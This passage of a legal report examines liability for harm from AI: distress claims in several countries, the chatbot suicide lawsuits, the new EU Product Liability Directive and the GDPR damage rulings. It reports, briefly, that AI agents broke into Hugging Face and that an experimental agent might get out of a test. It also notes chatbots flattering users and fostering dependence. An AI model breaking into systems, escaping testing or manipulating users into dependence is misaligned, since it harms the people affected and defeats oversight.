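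German law takes nearly the opposite position. Section 253 of the Civil Code allows money for non-material damage only where a statute provides for it, chiefly after an injury to body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination. Psychological harm counts as an injury to health only if it amounts to an illness. Relatives of someone killed or seriously injured also used to have to show that their suffering exceeded the normal reaction to such an event, but the Federal Court of Justice dropped that requirement in 2022.

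The courts also created a remedy for violations of personality rights such as dignity and privacy. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice upheld an award of 10,000 marks to an amateur showjumper whose picture a company had used to advertise a potency tonic. Such claims succeed only if the violation is serious and no other remedy, such as a retraction, can make up for it.

*AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar et al., 2026) examines whether India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers harm from AI. The Act's product liability rules keep the older approach to distress, counting mental agony or emotional distress as harm only when it accompanies personal injury, illness or damage to property. The Act also excludes free services, and therefore most chatbot use. Consumer commissions often add compensation for mental agony when they decide ordinary complaints about poor service, so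 a paying customer may do better with such a complaint than with a product liability claim. Kumar and colleagues have seen no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts so far.

### Lawsuits over suicide and delusion

American plaintiffs have brought the main cases about psychological harm from chatbots. The first prominent one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after becoming intensely attached to a character on the companion app Character.AI. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google.

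In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The only claim she dismissed was for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which came closest to a claim for distress as such. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling, which assumed, as such rulings do, that the mother's allegations were true.

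The litigation against OpenAI is larger and still undecided. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company over their son's suicide, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Raine had shown risk factors for years before using the chatbot and that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reports that makers of video games and social media have had considerable success with similar arguments about existing problems.

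In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined *Raine* with eleven other suits. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The number of suits had grown to 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None of the 33 appears to have reached a verdict, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence. A related federal case over a murder-suicide is proceeding separately after a judge refused to pause it, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over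 murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

The coordinated suits provide little evidence about milder harm. The original motion to the Superior Court of California covered eight of them, five of which concern deaths. The other three plaintiffs survived but allege a delusional disorder, two of them with suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought three more suits in October 2026, describes one death and two cases of psychosis. Tort law already recognises death and psychosis as injuries, so the parties can argue about causation, warnings and design without asking whether distress alone deserves compensation. Four of the original suits also rely on a Californian law that makes it a crime to encourage suicide, and there is no equivalent law against making somebody lonely.

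Cost also keeps milder cases out of court. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing the eight suits for trial would require questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. American lawyers in such cases usually work for a share of the award, and damages for a few months of anxiety would not cover the experts' fees.

State governments can sue without an injured client. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by eight attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. They cite the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI intended to make users dependent. Consumer protection laws generally allow a state to seek penalties without proving that any particular user fell ill, so these suits could cover ordinary dependence. But penalties go to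 the state, and dependent users would get money only if a court or settlement set some aside for them.

### A dependent user without a diagnosis

Suppose a woman subscribes to a companion app because she is lonely. After a year she talks to it for four hours every evening, sleeps badly, has stopped seeing two of her friends and becomes anxious whenever the service is down. She has not seen a doctor. The company knew from its own tests that the app's messages urging users to stay online had these effects on some of them.

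In England her negligence claim fails at the damage step, because she has no recognised psychiatric illness. Contract law gives her a better chance. English courts compensate distress when an important purpose of the contract was pleasure or peace of mind, as with a ruined holiday, and an app that promises relief from loneliness arguably fits. She would still have to show that the company broke the contract, for instance by failing to use reasonable care, and the award would be modest. In *Farley v Skinner* (2001) the House of Lords allowed £10,000 to a man whose surveyor had failed to warn him about aircraft noise, and thought the sum was on the high side.

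In California the claim fails. There is no general duty to avoid causing distress by carelessness, and a claimant who establishes a special relationship must still prove distress so serious that a reasonable person could not cope with it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* compares such users to gamblers, who rarely succeed when they sue casinos for exploiting an addiction. That comparison may now be too pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues note that in March 2026 a Californian jury found Meta and Google liable to a woman whose mental health had suffered from the addictive design of social media she used as a child. But the companies planned to appeal, and the woman alleged considerably worse harm than lost sleep.

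A German court would reject a claim for distress from a user who became dependent on a friendly chatbot. Dependence short of illness is not an injury to health, and providing a chatbot that she chose to talk to is hardly a serious violation of her personality rights. Suing in contract would not help, since section 253 of the German Civil Code, which restricts damages for immaterial harm, applies there too. In India, the product liability claim fails because the distress came without injury, illness or property damage. EU legislation would rarely change the German result, because the new Product Liability Directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and the GDPR compensates distress only if it results from a breach of data protection rules.

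Her claim is strongest in France, where the distress itself qualifies for compensation, but she must prove that the app caused it, and she was lonely before she subscribed. The research is inconclusive. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites a four-week experiment in which people who used chatbots more each day became lonelier and more dependent, but lonelier people may use them more. Another study it cites found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. A court would need evidence about this user, and would most likely make a small award or none.

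### Whether courts should relax the limits

The best argument for change is that the distinction between illness and distress does not reflect how much people suffer. In England, someone with mild diagnosed depression can claim, but someone who has barely left the house for six months cannot if no expert will diagnose a recognised illness. The Supreme Court of Canada abandoned the requirement for a diagnosis in *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017), noting that claimants with physical injuries do not need one. Canadian claimants must still prove that the disturbance was serious and prolonged.

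Courts have traditionally objected that distress is easy to invent and hard to check. They would have more evidence than usual in a chatbot case, because the developer often holds a record of every conversation, including how long the user stayed and what the system replied when she tried to leave. But the record doesn't show how she would have felt without the app. The total compensation could also be very large. OpenAI reported over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in a thousand were awarded 1,000 dollars for dependence, the developer would owe about 700 million dollars. That would be reasonable for harm that really occurred, but it is a lot to pay on the evidence of questionnaires. A developer facing such claims might also instruct its chatbot to end the conversation whenever a user seems unhappy, which would hurt the people it comforts.

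Liability for attachment could extend to taking a model away. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists the risk that a company discontinues a companion as one of the traits that can harm users. For example, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind all eight of the original suits, in August 2025 and brought it back within days because users protested. When OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, people who had grown fond of it were distressed. If dependence on a model and the loss of it were both compensable without further conditions, OpenAI could have owed damages both for keeping GPT-4o and for withdrawing it.

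This objection is weaker than it looks, because negligence requires carelessness as well as harm. Withdrawing a dangerous model with reasonable notice is not careless, even if it saddens users, whereas the owner of Lunus recovered damages because someone else's fault had killed the horse. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty for AI agents would not create such liability either, since ending a service is neither a crime nor an intentional wrong. The Canadian test seems a sensible compromise because it would allow a claim by the person who has barely left the house and exclude most people who merely miss a chatbot. However, the test would not help the lonely subscriber prove that the app, rather than the loneliness that led her to it, caused her harm.

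## Strict product liability in the European Union

In the Californian lawsuits over ChatGPT, the families' strict liability claims depend on whether a chatbot is a product. The EU has largely settled that question with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, which defines software as a product. The directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own was a product. The new rules make claims against AI developers much easier to prove, but only for a short list of harms that excludes lost money, ordinary distress and unfair treatment.

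### Software and its manufacturers

In the EU, software is a product whether it runs on the user's phone or the company's servers, and whether or not the user pays for it. This includes free chatbots, which India's consumer law would exclude. Free and open-source software is exempt only if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects.

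The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024), in the version sent for signature, say that information is not a product, and give media files and e-books as examples. This complicates claims about a chatbot's answer, which is information but also the output of a program. In the nearest precedent, an Austrian newspaper reader followed a column's advice to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

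A developer might argue that its chatbot is in the same position. The claimant could reply that a human wrote the column, whereas the program itself produced the dangerous instruction, and that, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The claimant seems to have the better argument, particularly if the chatbot generated the advice specifically for that user, but a court will have to settle the point.

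A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, including for their own use, or who markets it under their own name. A shop that puts its brand on another firm's chatbot counts as a manufacturer. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, a tax adviser who only uses ChatGPT to draft letters probably does not. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies somebody else's system and puts it on the market. Retraining a general model to give medical advice might well count as a substantial modification.

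These rules partly solve the problem of whom to sue. If a health app runs on another company's model and the model is defective, an injured patient can sue either company for the full amount. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. None of these companies can limit its liability to the patient by contract, so a cap of 100 dollars in the terms of service would not affect the claim.

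### When an AI system is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Poor quality alone is not a defect, so clumsy sentences do not make a translation program defective, but mistranslating the dose on a medicine label may. Courts have to consider how the company presented the product, who would use it, how people would foreseeably misuse it, and any ability it has to learn after release. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

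Warnings also protect defendants less than they do in negligence law. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes may help prevent a duty of care from arising, as a similar notice did for the bank in *Hedley Byrne*, but it cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

A harmful error does not by itself prove a defect. All language models make mistakes, and courts have no settled standard for how many the public should expect. A claimant cannot rely solely on a newer model making fewer, because under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A developer also escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is unlikely to work for hallucination in general, which is well known in the industry, but it could work for a new kind of failure. Member states may drop the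 defence in some circumstances, and Finland has decided to do so.

### Evidence and presumptions

If an AI app tells a diabetic to inject ten times the correct dose of insulin and she ends up in hospital, she has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile documents for this purpose and present them in an understandable form. Trade secrets do not automatically excuse it from disclosure, since the court can restrict who sees them. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.

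The court also presumes a defect if the app obviously malfunctioned, or if it breached a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm. Omitting logging that the law requires is one such breach. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect, as an insulin overdose would be of a dosing error.

Some claimants will still be unable to explain what went wrong inside the model. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. She can establish that difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Even so, the rules address much of the problem that Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine is meant to solve in American law, without requiring proof of carelessness.

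Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Swedish and Finnish draft laws omit the word "excessive", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. It is doubtful that the directive allows this, because it generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

### The start date and the late countries

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May 2026 the EU corrected this date from 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. Routine fixes to a chatbot would probably not count. An update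 that gave it access to the user's files and bank account might count if the developer had not foreseen the change in its original risk assessment.

Member states have until 9 December to turn the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 with less than four months to go. Adding the later steps in Germany and Austria that Januschewsky reports gives this picture:

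- **Law passed:** Croatia, Germany, Hungary and Lithuania
- **Draft published:** Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden
- **Early preparation:** Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania
- **No known public progress:** Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain

Some of the countries with drafts may have finished legislating during the autumn. The Dutch and Slovak bills were already in parliament at the time of the survey. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

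Delay matters to claimants because a directive binds governments, and an individual normally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. An injured person in Spain would have to rely on existing Spanish law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. In some cases that person could also claim compensation from the state for failing to act.

### Which kinds of damage qualify

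The right to compensation covers only three kinds of damage to individuals:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work

Losses that follow from these also count. The diabetic can claim her hospital bill and lost wages, and compensation for pain if national law allows it. The directive also abolishes the 500-euro deduction for property damage, which ruled out many small claims. If a faulty update to a photo app destroyed 40 euros' worth of pictures for each of a million users, every user who could not restore the pictures free of charge could in principle have a claim.

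Under the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The words "by themselves" leave room for a claim if one of these leads to damage the directive covers, such as when a privacy infringement causes a diagnosed illness.

All four invented examples, as described, fail under the directive. The million users who each lost 50 euros on a chatbot's wrong advice suffered pure economic loss, the hiring filter caused discrimination and lost income, and the man whom a chatbot accused of an invented crime suffered damage to his reputation. None of these harms is on the directive's list of compensable damage. The people whose data a company disclosed still have their data, and the recitals distinguish leaks from destruction. These people may have a claim under the GDPR, which the directive does not affect.

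The accused man and the worried data subjects come closest to qualifying, because either could develop a recognised psychiatric illness. But they would also have to show that the system was unsafe and caused the illness. The only earlier example that clearly qualifies is the dosing program that makes a million patients nauseous, and that harm is physical.

Strict liability is a heavy burden, which is a good reason to start with the most serious harms, such as death and injury. But seriousness does not explain why the list covers 40 euros' worth of deleted holiday pictures and not 50 euros lost on bad advice, which is at least as serious. A better explanation is that damage to property and data has a natural limit, whereas a single wrong answer could cost one user 50 euros and another 50 million. Lawmakers could have dealt with that by capping claims for financial loss instead of excluding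 them.

### Money lost through an AI agent

JPMorgan Chase's recent response to AI agents shows how much the exclusion of financial loss could matter. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. Customers may give their passwords to such agents, which include Meta's Muse. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank was worried about security. According to *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026), the bank's executives said that customers could be liable if an agent with their login did something they did not want.

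Other banks have taken a similar position. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the bank may hold customers responsible, subject to consumer protection law. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a comparable notice from Wells Fargo in November.

*Agents IA* (2026), from the French outlet ActuIA, connects JPMorgan's warning with the directive. It explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand in the EU will be strictly liable for injury, psychological harm and destroyed private data, but not for lost money. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a 500-euro invoice, and it sends 5,000 euros by mistake. The extra 4,500 euros are a pure economic loss. If the recipient has disappeared, the customer can ask her bank for a refund, since EU payments law generally requires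 banks to refund unauthorised payments. But the bank may reply that she authorised the agent, or that she was grossly negligent in giving it her password.

That leaves the agent's developer, whose contract with her probably limits its liability. Consumer law may or may not override that limit. If the agent had instead deleted the only copy of her wedding photos, the developer would be strictly liable and could not rely on its contract terms. The directive therefore gives her a stronger claim for the photos than for the 4,500 euros, even though she hired the agent to move money.

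Design can also prevent such losses. Hong notes that the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission had planned a companion law for claims that fall outside product liability. Its proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have made two changes to the rules on evidence for claims under national tort law in which the claimant has to prove fault.

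One was a duty of disclosure for *high-risk* AI systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes hiring software. A court could have ordered a developer or deployer to disclose evidence if the claimant had a plausible case and had already made reasonable attempts to get it. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

The other change was a presumption of causation. A claimant who proved that the company was at fault and that the AI system's output caused the damage would not normally have had to prove that the fault influenced the output. A reasonable likelihood that it did would have been enough, but the company could have rebutted the presumption. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

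In the hiring example, if the developer had failed to check its training data as the AI Act requires, a rejected applicant could have used the disclosure duty to find this out. The court could then have presumed that the failure affected her score. She would still have had to show that the low score caused her a loss, which is hard if 200 other people applied for the job.

The proposal left each country to decide which losses deserve compensation, so it would not have created new kinds of damage. It would still have covered more kinds than the Product Liability Directive, because it applied to any damage that national law already covered, including discrimination and financial loss. Its benefits would therefore have varied by country. In France, where the general clause covers financial loss, a claimant without a contract could have used the presumption to recover it. In Germany, a user who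 had lost 50 euros on a chatbot's advice would usually have had no claim to which the presumption could apply.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and that it would consider whether to try another approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

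### The dispute over reviving it

The European Parliament discussed the subject again in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which she said people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovation.

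The Product Liability Directive already makes the manufacturer liable if an AI system injures someone or burns down their house, so the charger is a poor example of a gap in the law. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is much better. A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which may be true of an experimental agent that gets out of a test. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim under it even if the agent were already on sale.

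On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the recent changes to the AI Act, argued that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports a similar view from the Commission, whose technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's group, is among those who have spoken of gaps in the law.

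Kokalari has a reasonable case for waiting. Courts have not yet applied the new product liability rules, and more rules would add to companies' legal costs. The 2022 presumption also relied partly on breaches of the AI Act, and the EU has postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But the AI Act can't replace liability law. Preventing harm is better than paying for it afterwards, but some harm will happen anyway, and the Act lets regulators fine companies without requiring anyone to compensate the victims.

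Reviving the 2022 proposal would help people who cannot prove what caused a recognised loss, but it would do little for those whose loss national law does not recognise. Helping them would require a new law that made financial loss or distress compensable, and the Commission could not get agreement even on the more modest 2022 proposal.

### Pure software in the United Kingdom

British law is further behind on software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old EU directive, covers goods and electricity. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that the Act typically applies to AI only inside a tangible product. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the Act may cover a smart fridge, for example, but probably not an AI system supplied on its own. The Taskforce also concluded that AI does not count as electricity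 merely because its output is sent through electrical circuits.

The claimant's location can therefore decide the case. A patient in Liverpool who takes a wrong insulin dose recommended by a standalone app would probably have to prove negligence. A patient in Belfast may eventually have a strict liability claim, because Northern Ireland is due to implement the EU directive, though Faegre Drinker reported in June that it had made no significant progress towards doing so.

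The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the product liability rules, and SCL notes that the review could change the position on software. Including software would help the patient in Liverpool, but would not by itself help someone who lost money on a chatbot's advice, because the 1987 Act covers only death, personal injury and damage to private property.

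## Non-material damage under the GDPR: the rulings of the EU Court of Justice

The new Product Liability Directive does not cover ordinary distress, but the GDPR does, because it gives people a right to compensation for non-material damage without requiring a medical diagnosis. The right applies throughout the EU, including in Germany, where section 253 of the Civil Code would otherwise rule out most claims for distress. Since May 2023 the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has explained in about a dozen rulings what the right covers, starting with a case about an algorithm's prediction of a man's political views.

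### Article 82 and its three conditions

Under Article 82, anyone who suffers material or non-material damage because of an infringement of the GDPR can claim compensation. The claim is against the *controller*, the company or public body that decides why and how to process personal data, or against a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The CJEU interprets the article as requiring the claimant to establish an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them.

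Fault is less of an obstacle than in negligence law, because the court presumes it. A controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In *juris* (2024), a German lawyer kept receiving advertising from a legal database after objecting to it, and the company said an employee had not followed instructions. PwC's *EuGH Schutz natürlicher Personen bei Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten und Schadenersatz* reports that the CJEU rejected this defence.

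If several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, each owes the claimant the full amount. This could help a person who cannot tell whether a chatbot's developer or its deployer mishandled the data, as long as both were responsible.

Many of the rulings look unfinished because the CJEU answers a national court's questions about the meaning of EU law and leaves that court to decide the case. The CJEU can therefore hold that annoyance may count as damage without deciding whether a particular claimant was annoyed or how much compensation the annoyance warrants.

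### No minimum of seriousness

The leading case is the CJEU's *Österreichische Post* (2023). From 2017 the Austrian postal company, which also trades in addresses, used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic criteria. It sold the results to organisations for targeted advertising. The algorithm estimated that one man, a lawyer, had a strong affinity with a certain party. The company did not share this estimate with anyone, but he had never agreed to the processing and was offended. He described great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure, and claimed 1,000 euros.

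The lower Austrian courts ordered the company to stop but awarded him nothing. The appeal court explained that Austrian law compensates such feelings only above a threshold of seriousness.

The CJEU held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. Article 82 mentions damage separately from infringement, which would be unnecessary if every infringement were enough. Other parts of the GDPR allow people to complain to a regulator, and regulators to impose fines, even when there is no damage.

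But the CJEU also rejected the Austrian threshold. The GDPR does not contain one, and its recitals call for a broad interpretation of damage. A threshold would also vary from judge to judge, although the GDPR is meant to give people the same protection across the EU. The lawyer still had to show that his feelings amounted to non-material damage, and the CJEU did not explain how to recognise it. According to an academic comment in EU Law Live, the judges could have been much clearer on this point, but the ruling gets much more right than wrong.

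In *Gemeinde Ummendorf* (December 2023), a German municipality had published a council agenda and a court judgment on its website for about three days without removing the names of two people involved. The German court asked whether so short an exposure could count as damage if it caused no noticeable disadvantage. The CJEU replied that national courts may not set a de minimis threshold in this form either. Claimants must show that they actually suffered damage, "however minimal", and that it differs from the infringement itself. The CJEU has repeated this formula in later cases.

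A threshold of seriousness, which concerns how bad the damage was, overlaps in practice with the requirement to prove that the damage happened. Someone who was irritated for an afternoon has little evidence of it, so a judge who finds the claim trivial can still reject it as unproven. Removing the threshold therefore probably most helps claimants whose reaction left some trace, such as an angry email to the company or a new phone number.

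### Fear of misuse

In July 2019 the Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's systems. The attack affected more than six million people, most of the country's population, according to Dissent's *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That Fear May Constitute* (2023). SCL's *CJEU rules that fear of a possible misuse of personal data* (2023) adds that the data appeared on the internet and that many people sued over their fear that it might be misused.

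In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (December 2023), the CJEU held that fear of data misuse can be non-material damage, even if nobody has misused the data yet. The national court must check that the fear is well founded, both in the circumstances and for the particular claimant. The agency has to prove that its security was adequate, although a successful attack does not in itself show that it was inadequate. This burden of proof matters a great deal to claimants because they cannot inspect the agency's computers.

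The next two cases concern how real the risk of misuse must be. In *MediaMarktSaturn*, decided in January 2024, a man had bought an appliance on credit at a German electronics shop. The staff mistakenly gave the appliance, along with papers showing his income and bank details, to another customer who had jumped the queue. An employee recovered everything within about half an hour. The CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough for compensation. If it is clear that the other customer never looked at the data, the buyer cannot claim merely because there was time to make a copy.

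In *PS*, a firm of German tax advisers sent a couple's tax documents to their old address, where the new residents opened the envelope. The couple claimed 15,000 euros, but nobody could establish what the new residents had seen. In its judgment of 20 June 2024, the CJEU held that fear of disclosure can be enough for compensation even if the claimant cannot prove that a disclosure happened. The claimant must, however, prove the fear and its negative consequences.

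Together, the cases require that the danger be real and that the claimant actually fear it. After a large leak, the danger will be much the same for everyone, since the same criminals have the same kind of data, but the fear will still differ from person to person.

On the same day as *PS*, the CJEU decided *Scalable Capital*, which concerned a trading app. In 2020 unknown people had obtained customers' names, addresses and copies of their identity cards. As far as the company knew, nobody had used the data for fraud. *Allegation of fear does not justify compensation* (2024), by the law firm Linklaters, explains that stealing data is not identity theft until somebody misuses the victim's identity. Customers can still claim for the theft of the data itself if they prove damage. Linklaters adds that a submission containing only standard text will usually fail, which is a problem for lawyers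 who file nearly identical claims for thousands of clients.

These rules are far more generous than English negligence law. The asbestos workers in *Rothwell* had good reason to fear a fatal disease and recovered nothing, while a Bulgarian taxpayer can recover for a well-founded fear about a leaked tax file. The difference exists because EU lawmakers provided for compensation for non-material damage in the GDPR and no statute did the same for the workers, not because the taxpayer's fear is more serious.

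### Loss of control, annoyance and humiliation

Some people lose control of their data without being especially afraid. The GDPR's recitals list "loss of control" among the damage that a data breach may cause, along with financial loss, identity theft and damage to reputation. The CJEU's *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (2024) is the main ruling on what this means. A woman held a share in a Bulgarian company, and the state registration agency published the company's contract online, including details that the law did not require to be public, such as her identity card number, address and signature. She asked the agency to remove them, but it refused unless she supplied a redacted copy.

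The CJEU held that even a temporary loss of control over personal data may qualify as non-material damage, provided that a claimant shows they actually suffered damage, however minimal. The claimant does not have to prove further tangible consequences, such as a fraudulent loan in their name.

The CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) extended the list to more everyday feelings. A man had applied for a job at a German bank through a professional networking site. A bank employee wrote a message saying that the bank could not meet his salary expectations and offering a different figure, but sent it to a former colleague of his by mistake. The colleague forwarded it to him and asked whether he was looking for a job. The applicant worried that the colleague might tell other employers or use the information to compete with him. He also felt humiliated that someone in his industry knew he had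 failed in a salary negotiation.

The regional court in Darmstadt awarded him 1,000 euros, but the appeal court in Frankfurt awarded nothing, because it did not consider humiliation to be damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU whether annoyance, displeasure, worry and similar feelings can suffice, given that they are part of the general risks of life.

The CJEU ruled that negative feelings can count as non-material damage if the claimant shows that he has them "precisely because of" the infringement. Causation is therefore an important limit on claims. The applicant would have been disappointed about the salary even if the bank had written to the right person, so he can claim only for the additional negative feelings caused by the colleague's knowledge.

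The ruling requires claimants to prove their feelings "with their negative consequences", although the CJEU had said a year earlier that they need not prove any additional tangible consequences. The phrase could mean that claimants must show something beyond the feeling itself, such as lost sleep or a job application the man no longer dared to make, or only that the feeling must be unpleasant. The second reading fits the earlier case better, but a national judge who wants to reject a weak claim can plausibly choose the first.

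### How courts set the sum

The GDPR requires "full and effective" compensation but contains no rules for calculating it. As the CJEU explained in *Österreichische Post*, national courts therefore apply their own rules on damages. These rules may not be less favourable than those for similar domestic claims, or make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise the right to compensation.

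The CJEU has added several rules about what may affect the amount of compensation. The most important comes from *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (December 2023). A German medical service that assesses people's fitness for work on behalf of health insurers drew up a report on one of its own employees, who was on long-term sick leave. He claimed 20,000 euros because colleagues could see the report. The CJEU held that Article 82 serves to compensate, not to deter or punish. The controller's liability depends on fault, but the degree of fault does not affect the amount of compensation.

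Other factors drop out for the same reason. In *juris*, the CJEU held that the criteria for setting fines, which include the gravity and duration of an infringement, do not apply to compensation. A claimant also does not get more because a single processing operation broke several provisions of the GDPR. In *Quirin*, the CJEU applied these rules against a German tradition under which damages for non-material harm also give the victim satisfaction, so that serious fault raises the award. A bank that leaked an application on purpose would now owe the same as a careless one, if the applicant suffered equally. That leaves deterrence mainly to regulators' fines. (He might well suffer more on learning that it was deliberate, and nothing in the rulings seems to prevent a court from counting that.)

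The rule also prevents courts from reducing an award because the controller meant well. In October 2024 the CJEU decided a Latvian case in which the consumer protection authority had made a video with a character who imitated a motoring journalist. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Judgement of the CJEU on the lawsuit regarding the compensation* notes that the journalist had not consented. A Latvian court ordered the authority to apologise but awarded no money, partly because the video served the public interest.

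The CJEU held that good motives cannot justify paying less than the damage suffered. It accepted that an apology can be sufficient compensation, particularly when nobody can restore the earlier situation, but the apology must, as Lexxion quotes the ruling, "compensate in full the damage suffered". Unlike an apology, an injunction cannot replace money. The CJEU reasoned in *Quirin* that an order not to repeat the mistake prevents future damage but does not compensate for past damage.

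In *Scalable Capital*, the Court of Justice held that a court may also award a minimal sum if the damage is not serious and the sum covers all of it. It also held that damage from a data breach is not by its nature less significant than a physical injury. The Principles of European Tort Law, by contrast, rank interests and put bodily integrity at the top. Under the ruling, a court may still award less for a leaked email address than for a broken leg, but it may not start from the assumption that data claims are minor.

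Nobody knows what full compensation for a month of worry would be, because the damage has no price apart from the sums that courts award. National courts therefore award widely differing sums, even within one country. In 2026, two German appeal courts awarded 750 and 2,000 euros for unlawful data collection through the same Meta business tools (Albrecht, 2026; *OLG Hamm*; *OLG Brandenburg*).

The CJEU does not itself award damages under Article 82, but the EU's General Court, part of the same institution, awards them under a parallel regulation that binds EU bodies. In January 2025 it ordered the European Commission to pay 400 euros to a man whose data the Commission had transferred to the United States without a valid legal mechanism. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reported that the case was under appeal.

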